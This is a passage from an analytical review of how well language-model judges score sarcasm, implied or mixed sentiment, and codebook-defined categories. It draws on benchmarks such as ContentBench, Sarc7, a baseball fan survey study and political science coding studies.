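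A model that never recognised sarcasm could still get 80% on the balanced set, where only a fifth of the posts are sarcastic.

A model that called every post sarcastic would score 100% on the hard set, so a high score there means little unless the model also does well on the balanced set. Gemini 2.5 Flash does. It made only four errors on the balanced set, so it called at most four of the 400 non-sarcastic posts sarcastic.

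Two of the sarcastic posts show what the weaker models missed. One praises a study of mindfulness before exams for "a statistically significant 0.8-point gain on a 100-point test", calling it the kind of "robust, scalable impact" we need. The other admires a result that holds in every analysis, "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". A reader who knows some statistics will notice that the first effect is tiny and that the second depends on a single person. Only 11 of the 59 models labelled the first post correctly, and only 12 the second. The rest labelled them genuine praise.

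Choosing posts that had fooled GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have made the hard set little harder than the balanced set. Models recognised an average of 52% of the sarcastic posts in the balanced set, and averaging Haman's full results gives 51% for the hard set. The posts in both sets were written under the same instructions to trip up a language model.

ContentBench provides much less evidence about ambiguous sarcasm, because Haman dropped every post on which the three labelling models disagreed. This removed 18 of the 518 candidates for the balanced set. Haman checked all the final labels, but no team of human coders labelled the posts independently, so posts that people would disagree about could have stayed in if all three models gave them the same label.

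Two of the labelling models had also written the posts, so models that resemble them may have an advantage on the benchmark. The top four models were all Google models related to Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Llama 4 Maverick recognised every hard post although it belongs to none of the three families, and GPT-5 Nano failed despite being related to GPT-5, so resemblance can't explain most of the results.

The codebook matters more for anyone scoring a survey, because it directed every model to look for sarcasm. It listed "sarcastic critique" as a category, defined as positive language used with an ironic tone to criticise. A judge asked to rate the hot dog comment for satisfaction from 1 to 5 gets no such hint. Gemini 2.5 Flash may well recognise the sarcasm anyway, but ContentBench didn't test whether models take sarcasm into account when scoring something else.

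### Ratings that neither people nor models agreed on

Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*. They had 33 people rate 25 short sentences from 1 ("not sarcastic") to 5 ("overly sarcastic"). The raters worked in 18 European countries, and most had PhDs. Seven models rated the same sentences, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o then rated them again with a prompt that had it play two raters and a judge.

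Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was only 0.25 for sarcasm among the people and the same among the models. When the same raters scored 25 other sentences for positive or negative sentiment, alpha was 0.95 in both groups.

Part of the difference in alpha comes from the sentences themselves, because alpha falls when texts get similar scores. The people's sarcasm ratings averaged 3.75 and varied less than their sentiment ratings, with a standard deviation of 1.07 compared with 1.60. But the raters also disagreed more about sarcasm. Combining the standard deviations with the alphas suggests that a typical rating was about 0.9 points from its sentence's average for sarcasm and 0.4 points for sentiment.

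Bojić and colleagues tried to write sentences that needed no outside information, but sarcasm depends on the situation, and their sentences hardly describe one. They classed "You've really outdone yourself this time" as overtly sarcastic, but it is a sincere compliment when said to someone who has just cooked a wonderful dinner. "Oh great, another meeting. Just what I needed" is easier to recognise as sarcasm because few people welcome another meeting.

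Some of the models seem to have found sarcasm in nearly every sentence. GPT-4's ratings averaged 4.36, above the human raters' 3.75. Llama 3.1's averaged 4.11 with a standard deviation of 0.31, too small for it to have given any sentence a 1. Yet the set included "I'm delighted with the new features in the app; it's exactly what we needed", which Bojić and colleagues intended as non-sarcastic.

The models' sarcasm ratings were also inconsistent across three consecutive days. For sentiment, the intraclass correlation between the days was at least 0.99 for every model, but for sarcasm it was 0.30 for GPT-4 and slightly below zero for Gemini. The narrow range of scores lowers this measure too.

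The people agreed with one another about sarcasm no better than the models did, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that human expertise remains crucial for detecting it. The figures also don't show that the models were wrong, because alpha only measures agreement within each group and the study never scored anyone's ratings as right or wrong. The result is best taken as a warning about reference labels, because even a very good judge would have looked poor if a researcher had used the ratings of one of these 33 people as the standard.

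### Errors in both directions

Television dialogue gives a model more context. SarcasmBench, a 2024 benchmark, compared language models on whether they could tell if a text was sarcastic. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task using 690 short scenes from television shows, about half of them containing a sarcastic line. The models had to decide whether the line was sarcastic and, if so, which of seven types it was, such as deadpan (a flat, emotionless tone) or polite (an insincere compliment).

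Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, at 57%, when the prompt led it through the decision step by step. This isn't much better than the roughly 50% it would have got by always answering "not sarcasm". Gao and colleagues also tried a prompt that had the model compare the emotion of the line with the emotion of the scene. As a human benchmark, a fifth trained annotator labelled the lines after the first four had settled on the reference labels. These are the shares that each got right:

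| Reference label | Claude, step by step | Claude, comparing emotions | Fifth annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sarcasm | 91% | 66% | 95% |
| Deadpan | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Polite | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Self-deprecating | 26% | 35% | 87% |
| Brooding (passive-aggressive) | 6% | 9% | 39% |

The low figures for sarcastic lines include cases where Claude noticed the sarcasm but chose the wrong type. But with the step-by-step prompt, its most common error on all seven types was to call the line "not sarcastic", which suggests it was reading the lines literally.

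The missed sarcasm may be largely due to the prompt, which instructed Claude to "assume the speaker is genuine" unless there was strong evidence of sarcasm. With a plain prompt without this instruction, Claude's most common error on six of the seven types was to call the line deadpan, so it had usually recognised that the speaker wasn't being sincere. Comparing emotions helped Claude identify more of the sarcasm, but it then misread a third of the sincere lines as sarcastic. Changing the prompt mostly changed how readily Claude suspected sarcasm.

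In the error that Gao and colleagues give as an example, every model mistook a sincere accusation for obnoxious sarcasm. Raj suspects that Howard is lying about where someone has taken a dog for a walk and asks whether they went down "Liars' Lane", which he explains is "A lane frequented by liars. Like you, you big liar!" He is teasing Howard, but he means the accusation, so the reference label is "not sarcastic". Gao and colleagues attribute the error to surface cues such as exaggeration, which can lead a model to see sarcasm where there is none as easily as to miss it.

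*Commander-GPT* gives examples of both kinds of error on tweets. A model given a step-by-step prompt took "the pa welcome center is hopping today" as a sincere report that the place was busy. The tweet's label is "sarcastic", and Zhang and colleagues explain that a welcome centre is likely to be quiet. To recognise the sarcasm, a model has to know that "hopping" means busy and have some idea of how busy a Pennsylvania welcome centre usually is.

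Another tweet describes "a bit of a #mantub revival" in the "#cbb house", the setting of the reality show Celebrity Big Brother. Zhang and colleagues list it as a cultural reference that one prompting method failed to interpret. The tweet is labelled "non-sarcastic", so the mistake was to find sarcasm in a plain report. Someone who doesn't follow the show could easily do the same, because an unfamiliar in-joke can sound like mockery.

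Sarcasm is still difficult for mid-range models in larger tests on real text. Inoshita and Mizuno tested GPT-4.1-mini on two sets of posts from a political debate forum and one set of tweets. With a plain prompt, it was right on 73% and 77% of the posts in the two forum sets and 70% of the tweets. Three elaborate prompts, which had the model look for contradictions or combine several clues, averaged between 70% and 72%, slightly below the plain prompt's average of 73%.

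Real sarcasm is probably harder to recognise than the sarcasm in ContentBench, but comparing these figures with the 99% that the best models reached there doesn't show how much harder. GPT-4.1-mini wasn't among the 59 models that Haman tested, and the reference labels for real posts contain mistakes and judgment calls that ContentBench filtered out. Running the same models on both kinds of text would show how much of the gap comes from the text.

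A limited search found no tests of late-2026 models on real sarcasm labelled by humans. *Focus on What You Need* (October 2026) still relies on much older models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4V. It reports that GPT-4V, without training on the task, found 97% of the sarcastic tweets in a set of tweets with pictures. However, only 59% of the tweets it labelled sarcastic were, and its overall accuracy was 71%. These figures imply that it labelled nearly half of the sincere tweets sarcastic.

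False alarms at that rate would be a serious problem in a survey, where most comments are sincere. If 50 of 1,000 comments were sarcastic, a judge with GPT-4V's error rates would find 48 of them, but it would also flag about 450 sincere ones. A manager looking for the angry visitors would have to read about 500 comments, many of them from people who had enjoyed their day.

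## Can judges score feelings that are implied or mixed?

A sarcastic comment usually contains a word, such as "loved", that a judge can misread. Many other comments convey a feeling without any emotional word, or mix praise with complaint so that the reader has to guess which mattered more. In tests that included human readers, models often recognised unstated feelings about as well as people did, and sometimes better. They are worse at predicting the overall rating a writer gave to a day with good and bad parts. The main study of that task didn't test human readers, so people may do no better.

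### Unstated feelings and mixed verdicts

Implied sentiment is a feeling that a text conveys without naming it. "My son has slept in his new cap every night since" is a happy comment, and "We left in the third inning" is probably an unhappy one. Judges score openly stated feelings about as well as people do, but to recognise the feelings in these comments, the reader has to know how children treat a favourite present, or that a baseball game normally has nine innings.

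Mixed sentiment can be hard to score even when it is stated openly. A reader can understand every word of "Great game, but parking cost $40" and still not know whether the visitor would rate the day a 9 or a 5, because that depends on how much the parking mattered to them.

Benchmarks often don't test how judges weigh mixed feelings. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) uses laptop and restaurant reviews that researchers have sorted into explicit and implicit cases. The correct answer labels the sentiment toward one aspect, such as the battery, as positive, negative, neutral or "conflict". A judge can answer "conflict" without deciding whether the positive or negative feeling is stronger, but a judge that scores a survey comment has to choose a number.

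### Baseball fans' ratings, predicted from their comments

Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, tested whether models could find that number. Five Major League Baseball teams surveyed fans after games in spring 2025. Fans rated their overall experience from 0 to 10 and were then asked to explain their rating. Models then predicted each rating from the comment alone. The main comparison covers 9,961 fans. The authors' company, Dimension Labs, owns the platform that ran the predictions.

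The best set-up, GPT-4.1 with a customised prompt, came within one point of the fan's rating 69% of the time and was exactly right 39% of the time. Its accuracy varied widely with the kind of comment, which Hong and colleagues classified by the presence of positive and negative keywords:

| Keywords in the comment | Comments | Within one point | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 4,239 | 86% | 0.69 |
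| Positive and negative | 767 | 68% | 1.20 |
| None | 4,189 | 58% | 1.58 |
| Negative only | 801 | 44% | 2.06 |

The comments without keywords are the study's closest examples of implied sentiment, although some may have contained emotional words that weren't on the list. The model did better on comments with both kinds of keyword, which is surprising if the main difficulty is weighing good against bad, as Hong and colleagues argue.

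Accuracy was also lower in the middle of the scale. The model's prediction was within one point of the rating for 93% of the fans who gave a 10, but for only 47% of those who gave a 7 and 34% of those who gave a 6. For fans who gave a 3, it was 85%. One fan in the middle range wrote that the game was exciting and their team had won, then described a "VERY unpleasant experience" with a vendor. The fan gave the day an 8, and the model predicted a 4.

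Of the predictions that were off by two points or more, 86% were too low. The rating scale causes part of this imbalance, because no prediction can be two points too high for a fan who gave a 9 or a 10. Without those fans, about 82% of the predictions that were off by this much were still too low.

The high ratings also make the model look better than it is. Nearly two-thirds of the fans gave an 8, 9 or 10, so a program that predicted a 9 for everyone would be within one point 65% of the time. Average error is a better measure of the model's skill. It was 1.22 points for the model and 1.96 for the program.

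The results by keyword have the same weakness. Fans who wrote only positive words presumably gave mostly 9s and 10s, so any high guess would be nearly right. Hong and colleagues don't break the results down by keyword and rating together, so it's unclear how much of the difference between 86% and 44% comes from the clarity of the text.

### A sarcastic comment and a rating of 10

One fan wrote, "I appreciated waiting in the long concession lines," and added, "Loved the strain in my neck." The model predicted that the fan would rate the day a 3, but the fan had rated it a 10.

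This mistake is the opposite of the one in the hot dog example. A judge that took "appreciated" and "loved" literally would have predicted a high rating and been right by accident. The prediction of 3 suggests that the model detected the complaint behind the praise, and most people would probably have predicted a low rating too.

Hong and colleagues think the fan enjoyed the day overall and wrote about the parts that stood out. The 10 may also have been part of the joke, since the survey showed fans the number they had picked and asked for a reason. Or the fan may have misread the scale. The printed part of the comment fits all three explanations.

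In a similar case, a fan gave a rating of 9 but wrote that a parking attendant had yelled, then added "great customer service". The model predicted a 2, so it apparently didn't take that praise literally either. Both cases show that a comment and its rating can differ, but neither shows a model missing sarcasm.

A better candidate for a reading error is a comment from a fan who gave a 1 when the model predicted a 9. The fan "loved the game", praised the staff's professionalism during a rain delay, and said staff had told fans they could receive additional free tickets. According to Hong and colleagues, no one followed up on the tickets. A careful reader might have suspected that the tickets were the real subject of the comment, but probably not that they had brought the rating down to 1.

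### Two prompts and three models

*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same authors, used a plain prompt that asked GPT-4.1 to estimate the fan's rating using only evidence in the comment. When they repeated the test, the model gave the same rating 87% of the time, so its errors were mostly not random. For the follow-up, they wrote a customised prompt with three further instructions: treat any overall verdict in the comment as decisive, otherwise weigh the good against the bad, and don't over-penalise a minor complaint in a strongly positive comment.

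The table compares the four set-ups with the program that always predicts a 9. A negative bias means the predictions were too low on average.

| Prompt | Model | Exactly right | Within one point | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | GPT-4.1 | 36% | 67% | 1.29 | −0.96 |
| Customised | GPT-4.1 | 39% | 69% | 1.22 | −0.83 |
| Customised | GPT-5.2 | 32% | 67% | 1.38 | −1.09 |
| Customised | GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 61% | 1.51 | −1.18 |
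| None | Always 9 | 16% | 65% | 1.96 | +1.32 |

The customised prompt raised the share of scores within one point by about two percentage points. Hong and colleagues believe it corrected a tendency to give negative words too much weight, which other researchers have also reported. If so, comments with both positive and negative keywords should have improved the most, but their share was 68% with either prompt. The share rose by about three percentage points for comments with only positive keywords and for those with no keywords.

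The new instructions seem mainly to have made the model give higher ratings. The share of its ratings within one point of the fan's own rose from 83% to 86% among fans who gave a 9 or a 10, but fell from 62% to 58% among those who gave 0 to 2. With the customised prompt, the model also wrote a rationale, but only after giving the rating, so the rationale can't have influenced the score.

GPT-5.2, the newer model, did no better overall with the customised prompt than GPT-4.1 did with the plain one. The comparison may understate GPT-5.2's ability, because Hong and colleagues wrote the customised prompt after an early analysis of errors and never tried GPT-5.2 with the plain prompt. GPT-5.2 was also the best of the three models on the unhappiest fans, scoring within one point of the fan's own rating for 71% of those who gave 0 to 2.

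A manager looking for angry fans may not need an exact rating. The best set-up flagged 94% of the fans who had given a low rating, but 43% of the fans it flagged had given a higher one.

Both prompts also had the model label its confidence. "High" meant the comment contained an explicit rating or a very clear overall feeling, and "medium" meant the cues were mixed or limited. In the best setup, 75% of high-confidence predictions were within one point, compared with 45% of medium-confidence ones. The labels could help a survey team choose which comments a person should read, but a quarter of the high-confidence predictions were still off by at least two points.

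The confidence labels depend on the prompt as well as the comment. GPT-4.1 labelled 59% of its predictions high-confidence with the plain prompt and 81% with the customised one, although both prompts defined the label in the same words. Accuracy among the high-confidence predictions was 81% with the plain prompt and 75% with the customised one.

### Is the missing information really not in the text?

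Hong and colleagues argue that a better prompt can correct a model's bias, but that part of the gap between its predictions and fans' ratings will never close. They reason that fans comment on the moments that stood out but rate the whole day, including everything they didn't mention. In one example, a fan arrived two hours early for a promotional jersey and didn't get one because of the wrong ticket type. The fan rated the day a 10, and the model predicted a 3. Human readers would probably also struggle to infer a 10 from that complaint.

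The argument must be right to some extent, because two fans can write the same comment and give different ratings. For any reader, human or model, the average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = (variance of the ratings among fans who write the same comment) + (squared gap between the reader's prediction and those fans' average rating)

A better reader can reduce the gap but not the variance. Hong and colleagues measure neither. They point instead to how consistently the predictions were too low, but a consistent error is the easiest kind to fix. When GPT-4.1 predicted a 6 with the plain prompt, fans had given an average of 7.4. Changing every 6 to a 7 would reduce the error without any new information from the fan, and the earlier paper recommends this kind of correction.

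The figures in the earlier paper do set an upper limit on what is missing. The fans' ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points and a correlation of 0.82 with the predictions. After the best straight-line correction, the typical error (the root mean square) would be

2.4 × √(1 − 0.82²) ≈ 1.4 points

This is an upper limit on the part that no reader could recover. The actual part could be much smaller if the model misses things a careful reader would notice.

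One of the authors' examples also counts against them. A fan who gave a 10 stated that score in the comment, "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2," yet both papers report a prediction of 2. The prediction is defensible because the survey asked about the experience at that particular game. But a reader who knew that the fan was explaining a score they had just given would probably have picked the 10. The prompts didn't tell the model this, or that about half of all fans give a 9 or a 10.

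A test with human readers could show how much of the gap is unavoidable, but Hong and colleagues say in the earlier paper that they didn't compare the model with human coders. They expect that coders would also differ from the fans' ratings. They cite a study in which survey respondents sorted their own answers into categories and trained researchers then sorted the same answers. Agreement between the two groups was modest (kappa = 0.46).

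The expectation is plausible, but neither paper tested it on ratings. The model's scores were always compared with the fan's own rating, so the results don't show that human raters would catch anything the model missed. Dimension Labs also has a stake in how readers interpret the gap, because both papers recommend the gap to businesses as a useful signal about their customers.

### Tests that included human readers

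Models do very well when a test has fixed answers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the original studies of those tests.

Emotions in real posts are harder for both people and models to judge. In Li and colleagues' study, where people labelled the emotions in their own social media posts, other readers and models matched the writers best when a post contained words such as "happy" or "thank you". Many of the posts with the worst mismatches had no such strong cue. In one, the writer introduced a pet, "Toki", with a smiley and mentioned that he was a ringneck dove. The writer reported love, excitement and optimism.

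On average, the models found 50% of the emotions that writers reported. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race found 29%, and other readers found 24%. The models were no less accurate, with 38% of their labels correct, compared with 38% for the readers who shared the writer's demographics and 36% for the others. Some of the models' advantage may come from Li and colleagues' use of majority votes. An emotion that only one of three readers noticed was dropped, and the five models generally agreed with one another more than the readers did.

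The lack of distinctive wording seems to matter less in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, a study of psychotherapy sessions that compared Gemini 3.5 Flash with six human raters on 450 remarks. The intraclass correlation was 0.80 for anger and disgust, which tend to have distinctive wording, and 0.73 for sadness, which is often more ambiguous.

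A model may read a text correctly and still give a different answer from the writer's. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) blanked out the words that writers had used for their own feelings in more than 33,000 Reddit posts and had models fill them in. GPT-4o did best when shown four similar posts as examples, but it still matched the exact word only 36% of the time. Many of the models' errors were near misses, such as "angry" for "furious".

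Shu and colleagues then showed three emotion experts 213 posts in which GPT-4o's word implied a different mix of basic emotions from the writer's. The experts didn't know which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, though they agreed poorly with one another (kappa 0.21). When they chose the writer's word, the most common reason was that it fitted the surrounding details better, so the model may sometimes have missed context.

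Outside readers' labels are open to the same doubt. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, gave crowd workers 990 texts that GPT-4 and the original human annotators had labeled differently. The workers, who didn't know where either label came from, tended to prefer GPT-4's.

Other studies did find that models and people read differently. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) used two models to extract what sentences stated or implied, about feelings and much else. Crowd workers accepted most of what the models extracted but consistently added more. In socially rich texts, the models were more cautious than people about what a sentence implied. The judge that objected to "astonished" in the teacher interviews made a similar error.

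A model can also find negative feeling where people don't. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach* compared a language model with five human annotators on 801 tweets about public health measures, using a statistical method that doesn't treat any rater's labels as the truth. By its estimates, the model recognised 63% of the tweets that opposed the measures, slightly more than most of the annotators did. But it also labelled 16% of the other tweets as opposed, while no annotator mislabelled more than about 6% of them that way.

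The most direct test of implied feelings uses literature and newer models. In *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 81 adults in Beijing read Chinese-language excerpts from 39 works, each in seven parts. After each part, they rated their response from 1 to 9 on three scales, including how pleasant it was. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the same parts, also without seeing what came next.

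Su and colleagues then looked for places where readers' ratings of pleasantness clearly moved one way while scores from a dictionary of emotional words moved the other way. This can happen when a sentence uses many negative words to describe a threat passing. A judge that followed the dictionary would get all 41 of these changes wrong. The three models got 61% to 68% right. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few cases the 61% could easily be luck.

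Over whole excerpts, GPT-5.6-sol tracked changes in pleasantness better than most individual readers. Its typical correlation with the readers' average was 0.73, while a typical reader's correlation with the average of the others was 0.52. But it was worse than a typical reader at placing feelings on the scale. Its ratings were 0.71 points too low on average, and its typical error was 1.29 points, compared with 0.99 for a reader.

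## Can judges apply meanings set by a profession or a codebook?

General knowledge helps less when a profession or a researcher has given words a special meaning. Automated judges apply such meanings best when they are written down. In a 2026 test on survey answers, the most advanced models applied a researcher's codebook more accurately than student assistants did. However, small models often use the everyday meaning of a category's name instead of the codebook's definition. When the standard exists mainly in specialists' heads, judges have agreed with the specialists less often than the specialists agreed with one another.

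An expert's preference can depend on a single word. A dietitian who compared two answers to a nutrition question preferred the one that said "milk" instead of "dairy" because it was more accurate. Many people use the two words interchangeably, but some products sold as "non-dairy" contain milk protein, which can cause a reaction in someone with a milk allergy. Readers can also disagree about a whole piece of advice, such as an answer that names a likely diagnosis, which may look helpful to a worried patient but reckless to a psychologist.

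Researchers also narrow ordinary words on purpose. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) compare two definitions of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records demonstrations in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings of supporters from its protest category. Labeling a rally for a president "protest" is therefore correct under the first definition but not the second, and a judge can't tell from the news story alone which definition applies.

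### Advice that worried the experts

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 prompts for each field, on subjects such as food allergies, anxiety and depression, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. GPT-4 and the experts each chose the better answer overall, then chose again on two narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate or easier to understand. In a follow-up, ten lay people per field, recruited online, picked the better answer overall.

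| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50%. The judge's preferences were closer to the lay people's than to the experts', and telling it to act as an expert moved them slightly towards the experts' and away from the lay people's.

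These differences rest on very few prompts. Every figure that involves the judge is a multiple of 4%, as it would be if Szymanski and colleagues had compared the judge with one combined verdict on each of 25 prompts in each field. In that case, the expert persona changed the net result by only one prompt per field, and the judge matched lay people on more prompts than it matched experts, by four in dietetics and five in mental health. Szymanski and colleagues report that this gap between lay people and experts is highly significant (p < 0.0001), but counts this small couldn't produce such a value, so the test presumably counted each person's answers separately. Pooled over both fields, the judge would have matched the lay people on 40 of 50 prompts and the experts on 31, a difference of only borderline significance.

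Combined verdicts would also mean that the judge was further behind the experts than the table suggests, because a majority is easier to match than one person. If a share p of the experts prefers the more popular answer, two randomly chosen experts agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For the dietitians, this is 0.75, which gives a p of about 0.85 if the split was similar on every prompt. A typical dietitian would then have agreed with the majority about 85% of the time, compared with 64% for the judge. If the dietitians were unanimous on some prompts and evenly divided on others, their rate could be as low as 75%.

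The persona had mixed effects on the narrower questions. In dietetics, agreement on accuracy rose from 56% to 67%, but agreement on how well an answer suited the individual fell from 56% to 44%. In mental health, agreement on clarity fell from 70% to 40%. Each field had 50 narrower questions, about ten for each of five aspects, so even the 30-point drop amounts to roughly three questions.

The experts' written reasons show in more detail what they noticed. One dietitian objected to an answer about the ketogenic diet because someone with diabetes needed to hear about its dangers. Another called a claim about carbohydrates misleading, since carbohydrates alone don't necessarily raise the risk in question. A psychologist described one answer as "Like harmful, bad" because it took "a couple nonspecific symptoms" and told the person what they probably had. The psychologist compared this to patients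 searching online and arriving with a fixed idea of their condition.

According to Szymanski and colleagues, the judge often overlooked such problems. In its explanations, it mostly repeated details from the answers and assessed how well the answers followed the prompt. It also tended to treat a more detailed answer as clearer. The experts sometimes valued detail too, but for one psychologist, "clear" included the effect on a vulnerable reader. The psychologist preferred a short answer about symptoms because extra information might worry someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

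However, the explanations are weaker evidence than the choices. The judge picked an answer first, and the researchers then asked it to explain that choice in two or three sentences. Asked this way, a judge is likely to defend its choice and has little room to discuss the answer's faults, so it could recognise a risky recommendation and still not mention it. Szymanski and colleagues don't report how often the judge preferred an answer that an expert had called harmful. On accuracy, it agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time.

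GPT-4 is also an old model and may have lacked knowledge that later models have, so the study doesn't show whether current judges would miss the same dangers.

### Newer models and expert taste

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested much newer models on another kind of professional judgment. It measured whether they could tell which research proposals would be preferred by experienced researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly preferred one to the other.

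The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match those preferences 77% of the time.

Fable 5's result could be partly luck. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so 60% is only two standard errors above chance. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, the chance that at least one would do this well would be roughly 40% to 50%. But pure luck is less likely because Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it had more computation to reason with, and showed a similar improvement when it scored proposals one at a time.

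The researchers' own standard was hard to establish. When they first scored the proposals, they agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, about chance level. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68% for judgments a researcher made with strong confidence, and to about 80% when the two proposals' scores also differed by at least two points.

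So the 77% applies to a selected set of clear cases. On an ordinary pair of proposals, a model that disagreed with one researcher might well have agreed with another. The selection should also have made the benchmark easier for the models, since it removed most of the pairs on which the experts disagreed.

At least some of the models' errors came from not following written instructions. The researchers used a rubric with an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models had the same rubric, but when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications suggested that fit with the question had driven the choice. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on such pairs by 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three pairs per model, but it suggests that a judge can be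 given the expert's rule and still apply a more familiar one.

Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some of the models. Baig and colleagues conclude from the justifications that the models often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning what made a proposal good.

A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before an hour of discussion. Six minutes per proposal is little time to decide whether a research project is worth months of work. A model that disagreed with such a quick verdict might sometimes have been right, but it would still be marked wrong because the researcher's preference is the reference label.

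Judges also fell short of human reviewers when *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) had them rank scientific proposals that addressed the same question. GPT-4.1's rankings came closest to those of a panel of human reviewers, with a Spearman's rho of 0.48, compared with 0.61 for an individual reviewer. The judges agreed with people most on detail and clarity, and less on novelty and feasibility, which depend on knowing what others have tried and what tends to go wrong. The 0.61 may be slightly inflated, because it compares each reviewer with the panel's average ranking, which may include that reviewer's own.

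Models can do very well in research when results rather than opinions decide who is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments, another AI agent ran them, and the models used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power of the best human expert to reach the same score. The estimate is imprecise, with an advantage between 1.15 and 4.37 times, but the whole range puts the model ahead.

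Sherburn's result makes it harder to attribute low scores on *TASTE* to a lack of specialist knowledge alone, although the two benchmarks test different skills and Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5. A model that designs experiments well can still be poor at predicting which proposal a particular group of researchers will like.

### Familiar words with narrow definitions

A codebook should make the judge's work easier because it spells out the specialist meaning. Halterman and Keith tested whether models follow these definitions, using three political science codebooks and thousands of texts that people had already coded. The codebooks covered US protests, political violence in Pakistan, and party manifestos. All the models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and anyone can download them.

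The Pakistan codebook defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent, as long as neither side is a state force. A violent clash between students and police is therefore a "violent political demonstration". Someone who went by the ordinary meaning of "riot" could easily choose the wrong label.

Halterman and Keith measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses texts that belong in a category or includes texts that don't. They averaged the scores across categories, giving common ones more weight. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.57 on the Pakistan texts and 0.61 on the US protests, but only 0.19 on the manifestos, which had 142 categories. Mistral 7B scored about the same.

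Two errors by Mistral 7B illustrate the problem. The manifesto codebook has a category for support of the welfare state, with the rule "This category excludes education." The model still chose that category for a sentence in favour of more education funding, and offered an education category as an alternative. In the other case, the model labelled an event in a news story a rally, although it fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. The story used the word "rally" in its first sentence, so the model may have matched that word to the category name without using the definition.

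Halterman and Keith checked 136 of this model's answers by hand. They classed 43 as mistakes of meaning or reasoning and found that the human label was wrong in 11 cases. Many of the other failures were simpler, such as giving several labels at once or inventing one.

To check whether the models followed the definitions, Halterman and Keith also altered the codebook and the texts. In one test, they added a note to the codebook saying that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. A model that follows the rules should reject the category only when both the note and the sentence are present. To pass, it had to give the right answer in all four combinations, with and without each addition. Both models they tested did poorly.

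In two further tests, they replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", or attached each name to another category's definition. The models' scores fell in both tests, so the models had been relying partly on the names. When Mistral 7B was given only names and definitions, removing the definitions slightly improved its score.

The test with exchanged names shows that the names influence the models, but they may influence people too. The test is harsh, and a person told to write "riot" for every drone strike would also make mistakes. The study didn't try it with human coders.

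A follow-up study on similar small models, *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), found more benefit from definitions. It had four models classify what one political actor did to another, using a codebook that separates actions described in nearly the same words. For example, an activist who announces a hunger strike against the security forces is coded as "threaten", one who carries it out as "protest", and one who ends it after negotiations as "yield". A judge that relied on the words "hunger strike" would probably label all three "protest".

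Given only the category names, the models averaged an F1 of 0.46 across the 15 categories. Short definitions raised this to 0.57, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.63. The definitions mattered most for distinctions that everyday language doesn't make. The models could already tell cooperation from conflict, scoring 0.89 with the names alone and 0.91 with the full codebook.

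An earlier system still did much better than any of the prompted models, with an F1 of 0.82 on the 15 categories. It compared each text with statements researchers had written by hand for the codebook, then used a decision tree to determine, for instance, whether an action had happened or only been promised. So the texts must contain most of the information that the small models failed to use.

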